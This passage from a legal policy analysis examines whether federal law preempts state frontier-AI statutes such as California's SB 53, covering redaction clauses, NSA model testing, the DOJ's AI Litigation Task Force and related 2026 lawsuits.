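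These cases weaken the strong form of the authority claim. The states were asking about a secret intelligence programme, which is much closer to the core of national defence than a company's safety policy is. The federal government still failed to get a general ruling that the Constitution excluded the states, and had to rely on Congress. But only one trial judge decided this, and because of the new statute, no appeals court had to review the decision.

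The frontier laws mostly require developers to disclose information about their own models, so they seldom raise the question that New Jersey asked. One exception might be the requirement that a large developer's transparency report state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the model. Under the June 2026 executive order, the evaluator might be the NSA. A truthful report would then publicly disclose the developer's dealings with an intelligence agency, and the federal government went to court in 2006 to prevent that kind of disclosure.

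The redaction clause helps here because it would let the developer withhold the NSA's involvement, explain the gap only as far as security allowed, and still comply with state law. New Jersey's subpoenas had no such exception, so the dispute had to go to court. New York's office should consider this precedent before using its power to add reporting requirements. Requiring developers to list every government agency that had tested a model would closely resemble New Jersey's question, and the office should extend the redaction clause to the answers.

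The 2008 statute might apply to some AI companies. It covers providers of electronic communications, and its definition of assistance includes more than handing over customers' records. A developer whose service carries users' messages could argue that it is a provider and that giving the NSA early access to a model is assistance. No court appears to have considered this argument. If it succeeded, a state couldn't require the developer to disclose that it had given the NSA access, but the rest of the state's law would be unaffected.

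The California Attorney General has already subpoenaed OpenAI about its agents' behaviour. Those subpoenas don't depend on SB 53, so its redaction clause doesn't limit them. If the Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI about work for an intelligence agency, the company would have to rely on federal secrecy law, as the telephone companies did.

### What California gains by conceding preemption

Under section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The clause doesn't identify any part of the act that federal law preempts, so it is hard to read as an admission that California has overstepped. Section 5(e) is also mostly redundant, since the Supremacy Clause already displaces any preempted duty and the severability clause protects the rest of the act.

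Arizona's immigration law included a similar provision requiring officials to implement it consistently with federal immigration law. The Supreme Court still struck down three sections of the law. The Court did mention the provision when it upheld a section on checking the immigration status of people the police had stopped. Arizona's courts hadn't yet interpreted that section, and the Court refused to assume that they would interpret it in a way that conflicted with federal law.

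Section 5(e) could help California in the same modest way. A company asking a court to strike down all of SB 53 before the state had enforced it would have to explain why the court couldn't read the act as yielding wherever it actually conflicts with federal law. The case would probably narrow to one duty and one set of facts. For instance, a court might hold that a developer needn't describe a classified test result to Cal OES but must still file the rest of the incident report.

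Section 5(e) may also matter to officials. California's constitution bars a state agency from refusing to enforce a statute on the ground that federal law prohibits enforcement, unless an appeals court has already reached that conclusion. Without section 5(e), Cal OES might have to keep demanding a report even if it believed federal law had preempted the requirement. With it, the agency could argue that it was following the statute, which by its own terms didn't apply. This is the clearest thing section 5(e) adds to the Supremacy Clause, although no court seems to have tested the argument.

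New York and Illinois have no equivalent of section 5(e), but this makes little difference. KPMG lists a severability clause in New York's RAISE Act as well as in SB 53, and Illinois has a general law with the same effect. A court could therefore remove a preempted duty from the New York or Illinois act and keep the rest.

### The Justice Department's task force and the courts

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, as Executive Order 14365 required. Her memo gave the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, Broadband Breakfast reported. The grounds for a challenge include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

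The clauses don't address the objection that a state law reaches beyond the state's borders, because a developer that follows a federal standard or redacts a document is still subject to that law. They also don't address free-speech claims, because a company that objects to publishing a safety report at all gains little from being allowed to redact part of it.

There is no public record of the Task Force suing over any of the three frontier laws. The Justice Department has taken part in challenges to at least two other state AI laws:

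- **Colorado.** On 24 April the department joined a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement didn't mention the Task Force and that its complaint didn't discuss the act's effects on other states. The complaint did cite the executive order's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.
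- **Minnesota.** In August the department supported xAI's challenge to a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

Neither case has produced a ruling that helps predict what would happen to the frontier laws. Colorado agreed not to enforce its act against xAI until the court decided whether to block it. On 14 May, the state replaced the act with a milder one based on giving people notice, so the court never had to decide.

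In Minnesota, xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. On 4 September, the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

The Colorado case shows that a state may change its law under pressure, whatever the merits of the legal challenge. The executive order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It required the Commerce Department to publish a list of such laws by 11 March, but the department had not done so when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case. A state that feared losing the money might weaken its law even if no court had found any part of it preempted.

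It's hard to know why the Task Force hasn't challenged the frontier laws. The clauses may have made them a less attractive target, but there are simpler explanations. No federal statute conflicts with them. Also, in Colorado the department joined a company's existing suit, whereas Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has called for California to strengthen it. The department's priorities may be shifting too. In November it set up another AI task force to coordinate its own enforcement in cases involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

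The federal government's secrecy about its testing would complicate a preemption suit. In September a watchdog group sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If the Justice Department argued that state laws obstructed this regime, it would have to show the judge what the regime required and which statute authorised it. The department could ask to show this in private, but a voluntary programme would still be a weak basis for preemption.

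The first ruling might come from a case in which the state is the plaintiff. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI could argue that controlling dangerous AI agents is a federal matter. The court might then have to consider that argument without the clauses, because the complaint is based on California's nuisance and unfair-competition laws, and SB 53's exceptions apply only to SB 53.
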